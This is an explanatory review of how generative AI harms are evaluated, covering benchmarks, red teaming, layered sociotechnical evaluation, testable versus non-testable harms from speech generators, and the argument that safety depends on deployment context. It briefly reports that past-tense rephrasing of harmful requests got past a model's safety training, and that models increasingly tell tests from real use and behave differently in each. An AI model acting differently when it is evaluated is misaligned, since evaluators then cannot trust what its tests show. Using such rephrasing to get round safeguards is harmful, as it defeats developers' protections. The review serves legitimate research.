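# Testable and non-testable harms of generative AI: what capability evaluations can and cannot show about risks to society

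## What tests of a generative model measure

Generative AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Companies test these products before release. In most tests, an evaluator enters a prompt, records the output and scores it. This can show that a chatbot gives false answers about vaccines or will help write malicious software. People also fear that synthetic articles might crowd out reliable ones, that fraudsters might take more money from more people, and that the public might stop trusting genuine news. An evaluator cannot tell from a single answer whether these harms will occur, though the answers are clearly relevant to them.

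### Models, systems and the risks they pose

A model, a system and a deployment are different things, though people conflate them in everyday talk. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on large amounts of data. A system adds the parts that make the model usable, such as a chat window, a filter that blocks certain requests or a connection to a search engine. Deployment means putting the system to use among real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) makes these distinctions in a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

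A test result applies only to the system that the evaluator tested, whether that is a model alone or a product built on it. The same model can power a homework helper, a bank's customer-service line and a companion app. In a product, a filter may block a dangerous answer that the model would give on its own, and a search tool may correct a false answer or introduce a new error from an unreliable web page. Results for the model alone may therefore not hold for these products, and even a test of a product does not show who will use it.

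Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definitions of these terms from international standards. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a disease-causing agent. Harm is the damage itself. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A live cable is the same hazard in a locked substation as it is across a playground, but the risk is higher in the playground because someone is more likely to touch it.

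A model that writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, is a hazard. The harm is an emptied bank account. The size of the risk depends partly on things outside the model, such as how many criminals use it, what the mail filters catch, and whether the bank stops the transfer. Ziosi and colleagues therefore warn that the results of capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, "alone cannot express risk". The results still help in estimating risk, because if a model really could not write a passable phishing email, its emails could not lead to an emptied bank account.

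### The main kinds of test

The most common output-based test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the set is fixed, evaluators can run it on two models and compare the scores, which developers often quote when they announce a release. TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark, uses open-ended questions to measure how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. But a fixed set can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than ability. It also stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top.

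In red teaming, people or automated tools play the adversary and search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this search can adapt to the model being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training. But the findings depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has, so a red team may find no misbehavior in a model that is capable of it.

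Dangerous-capability evaluations look for particular knowledge or skills that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to assist a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Developers tie these results to decisions. In 2025 several of them released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop such weapons. (Some evaluators go further and compare people who have the AI with people who have only the internet. By then the evidence includes what people manage to do, and the test has stopped being one of outputs alone.)

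Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe a directed evaluation as selecting a target, turning it into something observable, measuring that, and then judging the result. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives false answers to health questions. The target is false health information, and the observable stand-in is the share of answers that contradict current medical guidance.

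The developer first chooses the inputs, say 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether antibiotics cure a cold. The error rate will be higher if the questions are obscure than if they are easy. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the developer runs each question four times and collects 2,000 answers, noting the version of the model and whether it could search the web.

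Human annotators then mark each answer against a reference. They need a rule for half-truths and another for refusals, because a chatbot that declined every question would never say anything false but would be useless. A second AI model could mark the answers faster and more cheaply, but it would overlook any errors the two models share. Suppose the markers find that 240 of 2,000 answers, or 12 per cent, are false. The developer had set a threshold of 5 per cent, so the chatbot fails and goes back for more training. That threshold came from a judgement about how much error was safe enough, not from the test data.

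The 12 per cent figure describes one chatbot's answers to 500 questions, as judged by a set of markers. It does not measure the share of users whom the chatbot misleads, because real users will ask other questions, some will recognise a wrong answer, and some will ask a doctor before acting on it.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind want evaluators to look beyond a model's test score. They borrow from system safety, an engineering approach that replaced the practice of checking each component separately and adding up the results. The older practice works well enough for hazardous materials in a confined process, but poorly where software and people interact very freely. The researchers therefore sort evaluations into layers according to what the evaluator studies, and each layer takes in more of the model's surroundings.

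The *capability* layer concerns the AI system and its technical parts. Most work at this layer examines outputs, but it also includes checks on training data and energy use. At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study people who use the system or encounter its outputs. The *systemic impact* layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around the system.

Misinformation is their worked example. The health test above belongs to the capability layer, where evaluators ask whether the system is likely to produce false statements. At the human interaction layer, they ask whether people believe those statements. That depends on the person, the setting and the design of the application, such as whether it clearly labels synthetic content. Researchers study this with experiments that show people the material and measure whether it deceives them or shifts their views. At the systemic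 layer, evaluators ask whether widespread use damages public knowledge or trust in shared media. That depends on how a society shares information and whether it has fact-checking institutions, so the evidence comes from population surveys or measurements of how much false synthetic content is circulating.

Weidinger and colleagues mention an incident that fits the scheme well. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. A capability test could have shown beforehand that an image generator could make a realistic picture of a burning building. An experiment could have measured how many viewers mistook the picture for a photograph, but neither would have included the newsrooms that repeated the story or the investors who sold.

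Evaluators need not complete the layers in order, and the boundaries between them blur. Red teaming tests a capability, for example, but if researchers record how much trouble the testers had getting a harmful answer, they also learn something about human interaction. The systemic layer differs from the others in when evaluators can measure it. Forecasts and pilot studies can anticipate harm to society, but Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluators can measure it empirically only after deployment, because the effects take time and a certain number of users to appear. A developer who must soon decide about a release therefore has reason to favor the capability layer, which is where most existing evaluations cluster.

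### Construct validity

A test can be run correctly and still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe an example that Blodgett and colleagues exposed in 2021. Researchers had tried to measure harmful stereotyping in language models by looking at which pairs of words a model associated. Some pairs were harmful, but others, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were innocuous. Because a model could raise its stereotyping score by making innocuous associations, the score was a poor guide to how much harmful stereotyping there was.

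The invented health test would have the same problem if the developer called it a test of misinformation. Weidinger and colleagues point out that factual accuracy is not a sufficient proxy for the power to misinform. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to mislead anyone, while presenting a genuine photograph as proof of a false claim is a common way to mislead people. The developer could avoid the problem by calling the result "the rate of false answers to 500 health questions", which would be accurate but less relevant to anyone worried about misinformation.

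### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a system's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They attribute the gap partly to poor construct validity, since many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by shortcuts. They also attribute it to the range of uses, because testers cannot foresee them all. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently in the two, so testers could miss a dangerous capability even with a well-designed test.

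There is direct evidence that good benchmark scores can mislead. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

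The first of these studies may show only that evaluators had not thought to prompt for conspiracy theories and bad medical advice. A model writes these, so evaluators could have counted them before release. Bengio and colleagues take the study to imply that some harms surface only during deployment, but it supports the narrower reading at least as well. Better tests would catch harms of this kind. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests how developers could use experience after release to design such tests. For example, monitoring might reveal that AI-written computer code runs correctly but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. Developers could then test whether the code is legible as well as whether it works.

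This depends on somebody noticing what goes wrong after release. The 2025 paper compares this with medicine, where staged trials come before approval and reporting continues afterwards, because some side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate. A US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities responded by issuing a warning and changing the dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

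Incident databases for generative AI rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that the recorded events may be the most publicized rather than the most likely or severe. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions do not report them. There is even less data on slow, cumulative effects. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that AI could gradually weaken people's capacity to make their own decisions, and thereby weaken the institutions they run, and they say that methods for detecting such aggregate effects are lacking.

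The shortage of data makes the evaluation gap hard even to measure. To find out whether a test predicts harm, an evaluator needs the test score and a figure for the harm that followed, and for many harms the second figure does not exist. Without it, a good forecast is hard to tell from a bad one. The shortage also leaves open how much of the gap better prompts and better marking could close, since some of the harms people fear may not appear in any answer.

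## Where the line between testable and non-testable harms falls

The terms "testable harm" and "non-testable harm" come from *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a paper about speech generators, which are programs that read text aloud in an artificial voice or make one person's speech sound like another's. The researchers, based at Sony AI, wanted a classification of harms that would also show who had caused each harm and who had suffered it. They introduced the distinction near the end of the paper, in a short passage on future research, with a few examples and a list of typical features. Not all of the examples have these features, so readers have to work out what the distinction is based on.

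### The incidents and the definition

Hutiri and colleagues searched three public databases of AI incidents and an internal one, and found 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which they could trace harm to a speech generator. In one, fraudsters got €200,000 out of a British energy company by imitating the voice of its chief executive's boss. In another, a Telegram account offered to use synthetic voices for swatting, which means making a false emergency call so that police storm a home or close a school. Other incidents involved fake recordings of politicians, or companies that sold copies of voice actors' voices.

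For each incident, Hutiri and colleagues recorded the specific harms, the people affected and the people responsible. Categories from earlier classifications fitted the incidents poorly, so the researchers revised their own over several rounds and relabelled the incidents. Their sample is small, and even the 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) probably do not represent the real scope or frequency of harm. The way they chose incidents is a bigger limitation here, because it excluded any harm that nobody could trace to a speech generator, however large the harm was.

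A harm is testable, in their sense, if capability evaluations of a model's outputs can measure it. Their example is receiving dangerous or false information from a model. They list the abuse of public services, financial loss and pollution of the information ecosystem as non-testable harms, with pollution meaning that false or inaccurate material contaminates publicly available information. Sony AI's summary for general readers, *Not My Voice!* (2024), also classes the erosion of trust in public information as non-testable.

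Hutiri and colleagues took the testable example from earlier work on language models, not from the 35 incidents. Such tests were becoming common for language models, but evaluators of speech generators still relied on panels of listeners, whose ratings are subjective and often unreliable. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed published safety evaluations in October 2023, they found only four for audio and none for video. Many more harms were testable from the outputs of speech generators, but nobody had yet built the tests.

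### The four marks

According to Hutiri and colleagues, non-testable harms "often relate to" risks that are extensive in scope, play out over a long time, and affect society at large, and that evaluators cannot identify directly from model outputs.

A polluted information ecosystem has all four marks. The only incident the researchers placed in this category was a propaganda campaign in Venezuela, in which computer-generated presenters spoke with synthetic voices. Contaminating a country's news would take many such clips, some time and a wide audience. Hutiri and colleagues observe that social harms often become recognisable only after many incidents.

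The abuse of public services fits less well. One false call can send police to a school within minutes, which is a short time horizon, but overloading a police force would take many calls.

Financial loss may have almost none of the marks of a non-testable harm. In Newfoundland, fraudsters used generated voices to convince older people that a grandchild had just been in an accident and needed money. Such a scam is narrow in scope because the loss falls on one household, and it has little effect on society at large. Its time horizon is also short, since it can be over in an afternoon. Its only mark is that model outputs do not reveal the loss. An evaluator could establish that the software copies a grandchild's voice convincingly, but could not tell from the audio whether a grandparent paid.

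The researchers labelled six entries in their records "financial loss". In two of them, journalists cloned their own voices to get past voice checks at banks and a government service, and stole nothing. In another, an elderly couple nearly paid. Somebody had a synthetic voice, or what sounded like one, that was good enough to try in all six cases, but fraudsters reportedly received money in only three.

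The examples of non-testable harm therefore share only one feature: evaluators cannot identify the harm directly from outputs. Testable harms are the ones evaluators can identify this way, so it is reasonable to treat this feature as the definition and the others as features that often accompany it. Damage spread thinly across a whole society is usually invisible in a model's outputs, but so is a concentrated harm such as the theft of €200,000.

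### Two older ways of drawing a line

The marks that concern scope, time and society resemble the category of societal harm in an earlier classification. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 papers and sorted the harms into five themes. Four of the themes mostly concern particular people or groups. A system may demean them, deny them a job or a loan, work badly for them, or help someone to stalk them. The fifth, societal harm, covers damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment. People often feel societal harms only indirectly, and these harms need not arise from a single incident or from anything a system did wrong.

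Shelby and colleagues sort harms by what they damage, not by how an evaluator could detect them, so their division does not match the one that Hutiri and colleagues draw. For example, a grandparent's lost savings are non-testable but would not count as a societal harm in Shelby and colleagues' classification. Their list of societal harms does include misinformation, even though false statements are the standard example of something evaluators can test for. Hutiri and colleagues drew on this classification for their own, and their four marks seem to combine its idea of scale with a separate point about evidence.

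A non-testable harm also need not be a "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues use that term for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They put deliberate misuse, which would include the Newfoundland scams, in a different category, though they add that the categories overlap.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, come closer to a line based on evidence, because they divide social impacts by where an evaluator has to look. They drew on workshops with experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. Seven of their categories belong to the "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has settled on a use for them. These include stereotypes, privacy, uneven performance across groups of people, energy use, the cost of building and running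 the system, and the working conditions of people who label its data. Five broader categories require evaluators to look at people and society. One includes trust in media, and another includes the effect of AI on jobs.

The "financial costs" category for the base system covers what the developer and the customer pay, so it excludes a fraud victim's losses. Solaiman and colleagues mention fraud with synthetic audio under societal impacts, where they discuss weaponization.

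A base system also includes more than its outputs. Engineers can measure a model's electricity consumption before release, with tools such as CodeCarbon, so Solaiman and colleagues place it in the base system. Shelby and colleagues place the energy used to train a model among environmental harms, which are societal. By Hutiri and colleagues' definition, energy use is, strictly speaking, non-testable even though engineers can measure it directly, because nobody can tell from a chatbot's poem how much electricity was used to produce it.

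A chatbot's answers also cannot reveal harm to the workers who prepare its training data or check its outputs. Some of them have to look at graphic violence and sexual abuse as part of their job, and they may suffer lasting distress even before the model is released. An inspector could find this out by interviewing them.

### Kinds of harm or stages of one harm

Several harms are testable only in part. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. An evaluator can catch the false answer before release, but the test can't show whether a patient would act on it and be injured.

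Hutiri and colleagues separate hazards from harms, as safety engineers do, so a false answer found in a test is only a hazard by their distinction. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a definition that leads to the same conclusion, in which algorithmic harms are "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. If harms are defined this way, a test of outputs before release cannot find them.

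Being misinformed may, however, be bad for people even if they never act on it, and Hutiri and colleagues write of "receiving" false information. This brings the harm closer to the output, but somebody still has to read the answer and believe it.

Some harms follow closely from a model's output. If a model has memorised a stranger's phone number and prints it on request, the evaluator who finds the leak has already read the number. People may also feel the harm of stereotypes and omissions as soon as they see the output. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman who was hoping to marry her girlfriend and was sick of searching for lesbian weddings and being shown straight ones. Counting such results gives a fair idea of how often people will run into them, but it can't show how years of seeing them affect people's standing in society.

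In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply Solaiman and colleagues' division to the reports that developers and outsiders publish about AI models. They call its two levels interdependent. Evaluations of the base system flag potential harms, and evaluations of society show how those harms turn out. In almost the same example, they place measuring bias in outputs at the base level, while linking that bias to systemic discrimination requires a study of society. Solaiman and colleagues likewise connect each of their base categories to at least one societal category. For energy, evaluators can measure a model's electricity use or carbon emissions, but the environmental damage depends on factors such as the local power grid and whether a data centre takes its cooling water from a nearby source that is running low.

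This suggests that the line usually falls between stages of a single harm. A false answer can lead to an injury, and a convincing cloned voice can be used in a theft. Evaluators can test for the false answer or the cloned voice in the laboratory, but they need evidence from outside it to study the later stages.

This account has two weaknesses. One is that it works less well when nothing is wrong with the output. One of the 35 incidents concerns voice actors in Latin America who lost work and income to foreign-owned voice-cloning companies. The actors' prospects get worse as the cloned voices improve. An evaluator testing the software would record natural-sounding Spanish as a success, and would recognize the start of a harm only if they were already thinking about the actors.

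Harms also do not all have the same number of stages, or go through them in a fixed order. In a swatting attack, a synthetic voice deceives police officers, who then break down a door and may injure the people inside. Those people never heard the voice, and taxpayers with no connection to the attack pay for the police operation. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. They warn that primary, secondary and tertiary impacts are harder to tell apart than they first appear.

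Even so, dividing harms into stages leads to better decisions than sorting them into testable and non-testable. A developer who lists fraud as non-testable may see no reason to test for it, even though they could check whether the product will clone a voice without evidence of the owner's consent, or whether it refuses to read out a plea for ransom money. These tests would provide useful information about fraud, though not the number of victims.

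### Three meanings of "non-testable"

People who call a harm non-testable may mean that a model's outputs do not reveal it (as Hutiri and colleagues do), that no method can observe it before release, or that nobody can attribute it to AI even after it has happened. The table applies these three meanings to the examples. A "no" means that the harm is non-testable in that sense, and the entries are judgements about typical cases.

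| Harm | Do one model's outputs reveal it? | Can any method observe it before release? | Can anyone attribute it to AI afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False medical answer or stereotyped image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Injury to a patient who follows the answer | No | No | Sometimes |
| One household's loss to a cloned voice | No | No | Sometimes |
| Police time lost to synthetic-voice calls | No | No | Sometimes |
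| Polluted information ecosystem | No | No | In part |
| Lower public trust, or a society's response to stereotypes | No | No | Rarely |
| Electricity used per query | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental damage | No | In part | In part |
| Use of an actor's voice without informed consent | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row refers to cases such as that of Greg Marston, a voice actor who signed a contract in 2005 without realising that it allowed unlimited AI use of his voice. He later found a clone of his voice for sale on other companies' websites. The problem with the contract can't be detected from the clone's speech, but anyone who had read the contract and asked Marston about it could have discovered the problem before the clone went on sale. Evidence of electricity use also exists before release but is not in the outputs. Environmental damage is marked "in part" because some of it occurs before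 customers use the model, when the data centre is built and training consumes energy.

For harms that come from using a model, the answer in the pre-release column is "no" almost by definition, since the public has not used it yet. A company can still forecast such harms by looking at how people used its earlier products of the same kind, such as previous voice cloners, but forecasting is harder for the first product of its kind. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can trace how a harm came about only after it has happened, and they would like to see methods that anticipate harms.

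It is easier to show that AI played a part in particular incidents than to measure its effect on the total number. Investigators traced a wave of swatting across the United States to the Telegram account and its synthetic voices, so it is possible to say that AI played a part in those calls. It would be much harder to say how many such calls there would have been without AI, because people can also make them in their own voices. Similarly, if a fraud victim has kept a recording, an expert may be able to show that the voice was synthetic, but a rise in a country's total fraud losses could have many causes.

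Erosion of trust is even harder to measure. Hutiri and colleagues recorded an erosion of trust in public information in six of their incidents. In one, the mayor of New York used synthetic speech to call residents in languages he does not speak, and some felt misled. The researchers could trace the calls to a speech generator, but the incident reports don't measure how many residents came to trust public information less, or for how long. Classifying the incident as an erosion of trust is therefore a plausible judgement about the effect of such calls.

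Better tools could change some of these answers. Hutiri and colleagues mention WavMark and AudioSeal, which hide a watermark in synthetic speech for a detector to recognise later. Recordings would be easier to trace to the model that made them if developers used such watermarks widely and fraudsters could not remove them or switch to a program without them. A watermark would still not show whether a recording had changed anyone's mind.

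A harm can be non-testable in any of the three senses and still be measurable. Banks can add up stolen money, and police forces can count the hours they spend on false calls. Solaiman and colleagues suggest measuring trust through repeated surveys in several countries, and effects on the labor market through unemployment rates and the pay for particular skills. These measurements can show a change but often leave its cause uncertain. Hutiri and colleagues want researchers to study non-testable harms by following harm pathways, the chains of events that lead from a model to the damage, and by finding out what makes some people more vulnerable than others.

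Researchers can also assess conditions in the society where a model will be released. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes how to assess a society's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI. A government could do this before a model's release and without access to the model.

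## Why the same output can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another

Assessing a society before a model's release makes sense only if the setting affects how much harm the model does. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety have no answer until somebody specifies a setting. They write mainly about misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework as well as fraud. Their reasoning also applies to other harms, and in a general form it has four steps:

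1. A capability evaluation observes only a model's outputs, under inputs that the evaluator chose.
2. Whether harm follows also depends on who uses the output, what they use it for, and which safeguards surround them.
3. Two settings can therefore share every test result and still differ in harm.
4. So harm is not a function of test results.

Suppose using a model causes great harm in one setting and none in another, while its test results stay the same. Any rule that calculates harm from those results alone will give the same answer for both settings, so it must be wrong about at least one. A single pair of such settings is enough to prove that test results alone cannot determine how much harm a model causes in each setting.

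Test results could still be a good guide to harm even though they don't determine it. Age, for example, is a good guide to a child's height, although two seven-year-olds can be different heights.

### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an email that tells an employee a project deadline is close and asks them to open a link. A colleague could send it with a link to the project, and a fraudster could send the same words with a link to a page that steals the employee's password. The malicious part is the web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. An evaluator could score a hundred such emails from the model for clarity and persuasiveness, and the scores would be the same whether honest people or fraudsters later used the model.

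Developers cannot easily prevent this kind of misuse by training the model. A model can refuse requests that mention phishing, but a fraudster can ask for a deadline reminder and use that as the phishing email. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to stop writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to target the places where attackers use the output, with tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

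They see the same pattern in disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still aid disinformation if someone put its accurate summaries of news stories in a misleading context. True but misleading material can do more damage than falsehoods. In research they cite on vaccine hesitancy, it had 50 times the effect of false information on social media.

One response is to give the model more context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a filter that looks only at content will turn away some legitimate users and let some adversaries through, wherever the developer sets the threshold. Guessing the user's purpose from the request doesn't help much, because an adversary can invent one. The paper proposes verifying users instead, for example by checking which institution they belong to. That could work for questions about dangerous pathogens, which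 few people have a professional reason to ask, but it would do little to prevent phishing, because almost everyone has a good reason to write emails.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers came to a similar view of machinery in the 1950s. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, told MIT News that aerospace engineers created system safety in that decade for US intercontinental missiles. The standard techniques had missed problems in how components interacted, and many missiles and aircraft were lost or nearly lost before anyone noticed these problems. Weidinger and colleagues later borrowed from system safety.

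In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson explains why techniques that study each part of a system separately fell short. They work if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and interact in simple ways. Systems that combine software, machinery and people often meet neither condition.

Her basic example is a valve, which an engineer can test on its own to find out how reliably it opens and closes. But "safety can be determined only in the context of the whole", and it makes no sense to call the valve safe without knowing which plant it is in. One chemical reactor in the book needs water flowing into its condenser whenever catalyst is added. The water and catalyst valves could both respond correctly to every command, and the reactor could still overheat because the software opened them in the wrong order.

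The danger posed by a software error can depend on the machine that runs it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. The software error implicated in the deaths at one hospital was also present in another machine, the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks (physical safety mechanisms) limited its consequences. The designers of the Therac-25 had decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks because a computer could monitor the hardware. A test that found the error would have given the same result for both machines, even though the danger to patients was very different.

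Fixing the error would have helped, but Leveson and Turner report that fixing each flaw as it came to light did not make the Therac-25 safe. They argue that complex software will always contain another bug, so the system around it should be safe even when the software fails.

Tests of AI still concentrate on the model and its output more than on how people use them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, from 257 academic papers. They found that 57.3 per cent assessed the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent how users interact with the output (some measures fell into more than one group). Nearly all the measures of trust focused on users, whereas 87.5 per cent of the fairness measures focused on the model or its output. The main search ended in August 2023, so the collection includes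 few tests designed for recent chatbots.

The comparison between a model and a valve is imperfect, because the engineer who chooses a valve knows which plant it is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the settings in which people will use it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that each use has its own users, institutional norms and aims. They conclude that testing the model alone cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, which appear only when the model is combined with an application. If they are right, the argument from context applies even more to chatbots than to valves.

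Leveson's remedy, however, is harder to apply to chatbots. She would identify the constraints that keep the whole system safe and make particular people responsible for enforcing each one. An aircraft manufacturer and its regulator can do that. When a phishing email goes out, the chatbot's developer and the recipient's mail provider and bank all have some control over what happens, but nobody manages all three. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends her accident model for AI but leaves open whether its usefulness will carry over.

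### Harms that vary with the setting and harms that do not

The second premise has exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful however it is used, including sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. By testing whether a model produces such material, an evaluator can find the problem without knowing anything about the user.

They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. Such an image could look the same as one made with consent, and they withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model has no information about whether the subject consented.

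Even correct advice can be dangerous for some people. Suggesting a day of fasting, for example, is riskier if the user takes insulin. Narayanan and Kapoor leave overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside their argument and say that studying models makes sense there. They cite an investigation in which most models often gave incorrect answers to questions about the election.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how the safety of the same answer varies with the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge then rated the safety of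 each answer on a seven-point scale, both for a generic user and for the profiled clients.

The judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe", for the generic user. The same answers got about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, across all three models and in both health and finance. For clients with low vulnerability, the answers got 5 or 6. For clients with medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

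A language model rated the advice, and nobody acted on it. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on trial examples but did not formally check its ratings against those of human experts. The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge might give lower scores simply because its prompt mentions somebody's debts and illnesses. Still, a drop is what one would expect, and it suggests that harm depends on context for ordinary advice as well as for deliberate misuse.

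### Where to intervene

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter *Jural Networks* on AI and law, replied to the essay in May 2024 with a post called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He agrees with many of its points, but thinks it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and at other times by changing the system around it or the way people deploy it. He thinks choosing the best of these options takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling one out are unhelpful.

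O'Keefe's reply doesn't refute any of the argument's four steps, because it is about where developers should act, not what tests can establish. Replacing a valve that sticks makes a plant safer, even though nobody can certify the plant by inspecting the valve. The reply does show that "work on the model is pointless" doesn't follow from "tests of the model do not determine harm". Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it follows, but they do say that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside the model, which is where they and O'Keefe differ.

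Who is right seems to depend on the harm. A model can't determine whether the subject of an intimate image consented, but the developer can make it refuse to produce any nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile tradeoff, and one that many developers make. The block is practical without the model assessing context because it prevents relatively little legitimate use, whereas a block on all emails would prevent far too much.

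Developers have several ways to impose such a block. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for hard limits on what a model will do that should hold even when an adversary tries to get around them. They describe controls on the training data and changes to the model's weights or internal representations, which both act on the model itself, as well as guardrails around the finished system. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports that its members use or study both model-level and system-level protections, and it documents the known limitations of each.

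Wang and colleagues generally want governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technical properties of models, but they allow an exception that supports O'Keefe. A rule about models can be justified if rules about uses would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They have in mind catastrophic or irreversible damage, where punishing someone afterwards may not be enough. A biological weapon could meet these conditions, but phishing probably does not, since mail filters already stop many attempts and the police can pursue fraudsters afterwards.

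### When a test can rule a harm out

Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming should not be expected to show whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. This is true of misuse in general, but a test might still rule out a particular harm. A model that cannot do X cannot cause harm by doing X, whoever uses it. If a model fails a test of X, the result can therefore rule out that harm, although a pass does not show that the harm will happen. In the notation used above, T(m) does not determine H(m, s), but it may set an upper limit on it in every setting.

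Capability evaluations work best when the harm requires a rare skill that potential perpetrators lack and cannot get elsewhere. Suppose producing a certain pathogen depends on a laboratory technique that only a few specialists have mastered. If a model's advice on the technique is useless, it will not get a novice past that step in any country or under any safeguards. Even with good advice, the novice still has to obtain materials, keep the cells alive, avoid infection and find a way to spread the pathogen. A good score shows that one obstacle is smaller, and how much this matters depends on the other obstacles.

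The evaluator also has to test the right skill. OpenAI compared a language model with the internet as a source of information about biological threats. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the internet was a sensible baseline, but objected that an attacker also needs a laboratory and equipment, and that OpenAI did not test whether AI could help acquire them. Even a clear finding that the model added no useful information would not have ruled out that kind of help.

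A negative result may also mean only that the evaluator did not try hard enough, or that the model recognised the test. It can go out of date too, because users may later fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to new tools. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects of such changes are often unpredictable.

A developer that builds the best attack it can to test its model may discover that the model is useful for hacking and that it has no way to prevent this. It would then have to admit this when releasing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many developers would rather not find out, so they want outsiders to lead this testing. They would also treat a positive result as an early warning, because defenders would want time to prepare for a model that could run a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media profiles to stealing data and hiding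 the traces.

A low capability score can't rule out a harm that poor output can cause. For example, someone could send a town council 20,000 chatbot-written objections to a planning application. If the objections were repetitive and badly argued, a test of persuasive writing would correctly have given the chatbot a low score, but the clerks would still have to read them all, or stop reading and risk missing letters from people who live next door. The harm comes from the number of objections and how little effort they took to produce. An evaluator could instead test whether a chatbot can produce passable letters with little effort. Failing that test would rule out the harm, but every current chatbot would pass.

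Harm can also result from a model's lack of skill. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who relies too much on an empathetic chatbot for their mental health and puts off seeing a professional. A low score for the quality of the chatbot's support would not rule out this harm, because people may keep using a chatbot that comforts them without helping them.

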